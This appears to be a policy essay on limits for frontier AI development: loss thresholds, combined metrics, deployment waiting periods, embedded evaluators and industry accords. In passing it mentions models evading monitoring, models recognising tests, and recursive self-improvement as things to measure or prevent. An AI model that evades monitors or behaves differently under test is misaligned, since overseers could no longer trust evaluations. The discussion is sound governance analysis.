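A model can improve its loss by the same amount by getting much better at a few tokens or about 4% better at every token, for example by giving each correct token a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. A model that improves in the first way may have learned to do something new and dangerous, while one that improves in the second way has probably just become slightly more fluent.

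The relationship between loss and ability also changes over time. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that the index of abilities did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as OpenAI's loss did. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an extrapolation from a few striking cases, and he presents it as one.

Yudkowsky's objection is a strong one against anyone who claims to know that a model is safe because its loss is above some figure. No evidence shows that models with a loss of 0.71 are tolerable and models with a loss of 0.69 are not, so the first limit would be partly arbitrary wherever companies set it.

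But the objection is at least as damaging to the existing frameworks, which depend on predicting the abilities themselves. A company that can't predict what its next model will be able to do will struggle to list the right dangers and prepare a test for each. A limit on loss works without that prediction, because it only requires the company to stop at an agreed point, look for abilities it didn't expect, and show that it can monitor the model before going further. On balance, the objection is a reason to prefer limits of this kind, provided nobody treats the distance to the limit as a measure of safety.

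It also favours limits that are close together, because they reduce how badly a company can be surprised between one stop and the next. But closer limits mean more frequent stops. At its recent rate, OpenAI would reach a new limit about every seven weeks if limits were 0.02 apart, and about every four months if they were 0.05 apart. Choosing the spacing means weighing the harm from a surprise against the losses from a stop, so companies would still need the trade-off approach for that decision.

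Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume development, or will find out soon. A company might therefore reach a limit and have no way past it, however the limits are spaced. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it could not build the highest safeguards and partly because it would have had to stop alone. A shared limit addresses only the second problem, so several companies could end up wanting to abandon the promise together.

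### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and tracking other measures alongside it, including a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring as measured in direct tests, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. 机器之心 adds how much people remain involved in that research. Evaluators working inside each company would check the measurements, including those of unreleased models.

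Combining several measures would cover the worst gap in a limit on loss. If companies had to stop when any one measure reached its limit, o3 would have triggered a suitable limit on overall ability even though its loss looked unremarkable. But if they had to stop only when every measure reached its limit, they could continue until the least sensitive one did.

The extra measures also bring back problems that loss mostly avoids, which is why loss is attractive. Benchmarks become too easy, models can recognise tests, and Anthropic and METR could not establish whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. The measures that capture what loss misses are all less precise than loss.

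The amount of computing power used to train a model is easier to count, but it has become a poor substitute. Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define a frontier model. Better training methods had let Anthropic build more capable models with less computing power. Loss would at least reflect that improvement, unlike a count of operations.

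### Limiting speed

Any limit on what a model can do leaves companies free to improve their methods while they wait. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Kaplan raised this too. At the pace Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, a company that stopped at a limit for a year could return with training methods 2.8 times as efficient, and its next model might be a much larger step than the last. A pause meant to prevent a jump in capability could therefore lead to one later, unless the next limit was close enough to stop it.

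Stein-Perlman concluded that companies should restrict AI research itself. He preferred caps on computing power or, failing that, delays before deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved in a similar direction. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-like access, having democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

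Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements. Risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators would show people what the models can do. The other two elements are speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader effort to pace the frontier. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because of its benefits and because authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

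Faisal explains that, under the speed limit, a company that trained a new model advancing the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Evaluators could test the model during that time, before it helped to build its successor.

The company could still use its previous model, so it would lose less than the full waiting period. Suppose the old model helps researchers complete a units of work a day and the new one b units, and the wait lasts d days. As long as the next model takes longer than that to develop, the wait delays it by

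d × (1 − a/b)

With a 30-day wait, a company whose new model makes research 1.5 times as fast finishes the next model 10 days later than it otherwise would. If the new model makes research three times as fast, the delay is 20 days. The rule therefore slows a company only a little when progress is gradual and most after a large jump, and nobody has to predict the jump or measure its size.

It has two weaknesses. First, the wait ends on a fixed day whether or not the evaluators have found anything alarming, so the company needs another rule, or good judgement, to decide what happens then. Second, outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using, so the rule depends on evaluators working inside the company. Amodei's plan includes such evaluators. Anthropic had already begun working with them, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI had made the same commitment.

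Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and protecting its models' weights. At the recent rate, the time horizons METR measures grow by about 40% in six weeks, so the delay is modest but not trivial. It is voluntary, and Anthropic chose its length.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has to assume careful work and moderate caution will make the risks acceptable. If that assumption is wrong, a slower company reaches the same danger a little later. The extra time helps only if researchers can use it to learn something that changes what the company does next.

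### What the White House accord adds

American companies have already accepted one shared agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. When Altman endorsed Pachocki's essay, he wrote that the labs had agreed "to establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", and he thought a discussion of perplexity could further those goals. Amodei wrote that the accord had advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

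According to these two accounts, the accord commits companies to developing standards and encourages them to let evaluators in. Neither man mentions a limit on loss, ability or speed, or any duty to stop. Companies could use the accord to negotiate such a limit, and embedded evaluators could check whether they kept to it. The companies would still have to agree on the number and on what a company must show before going beyond it.
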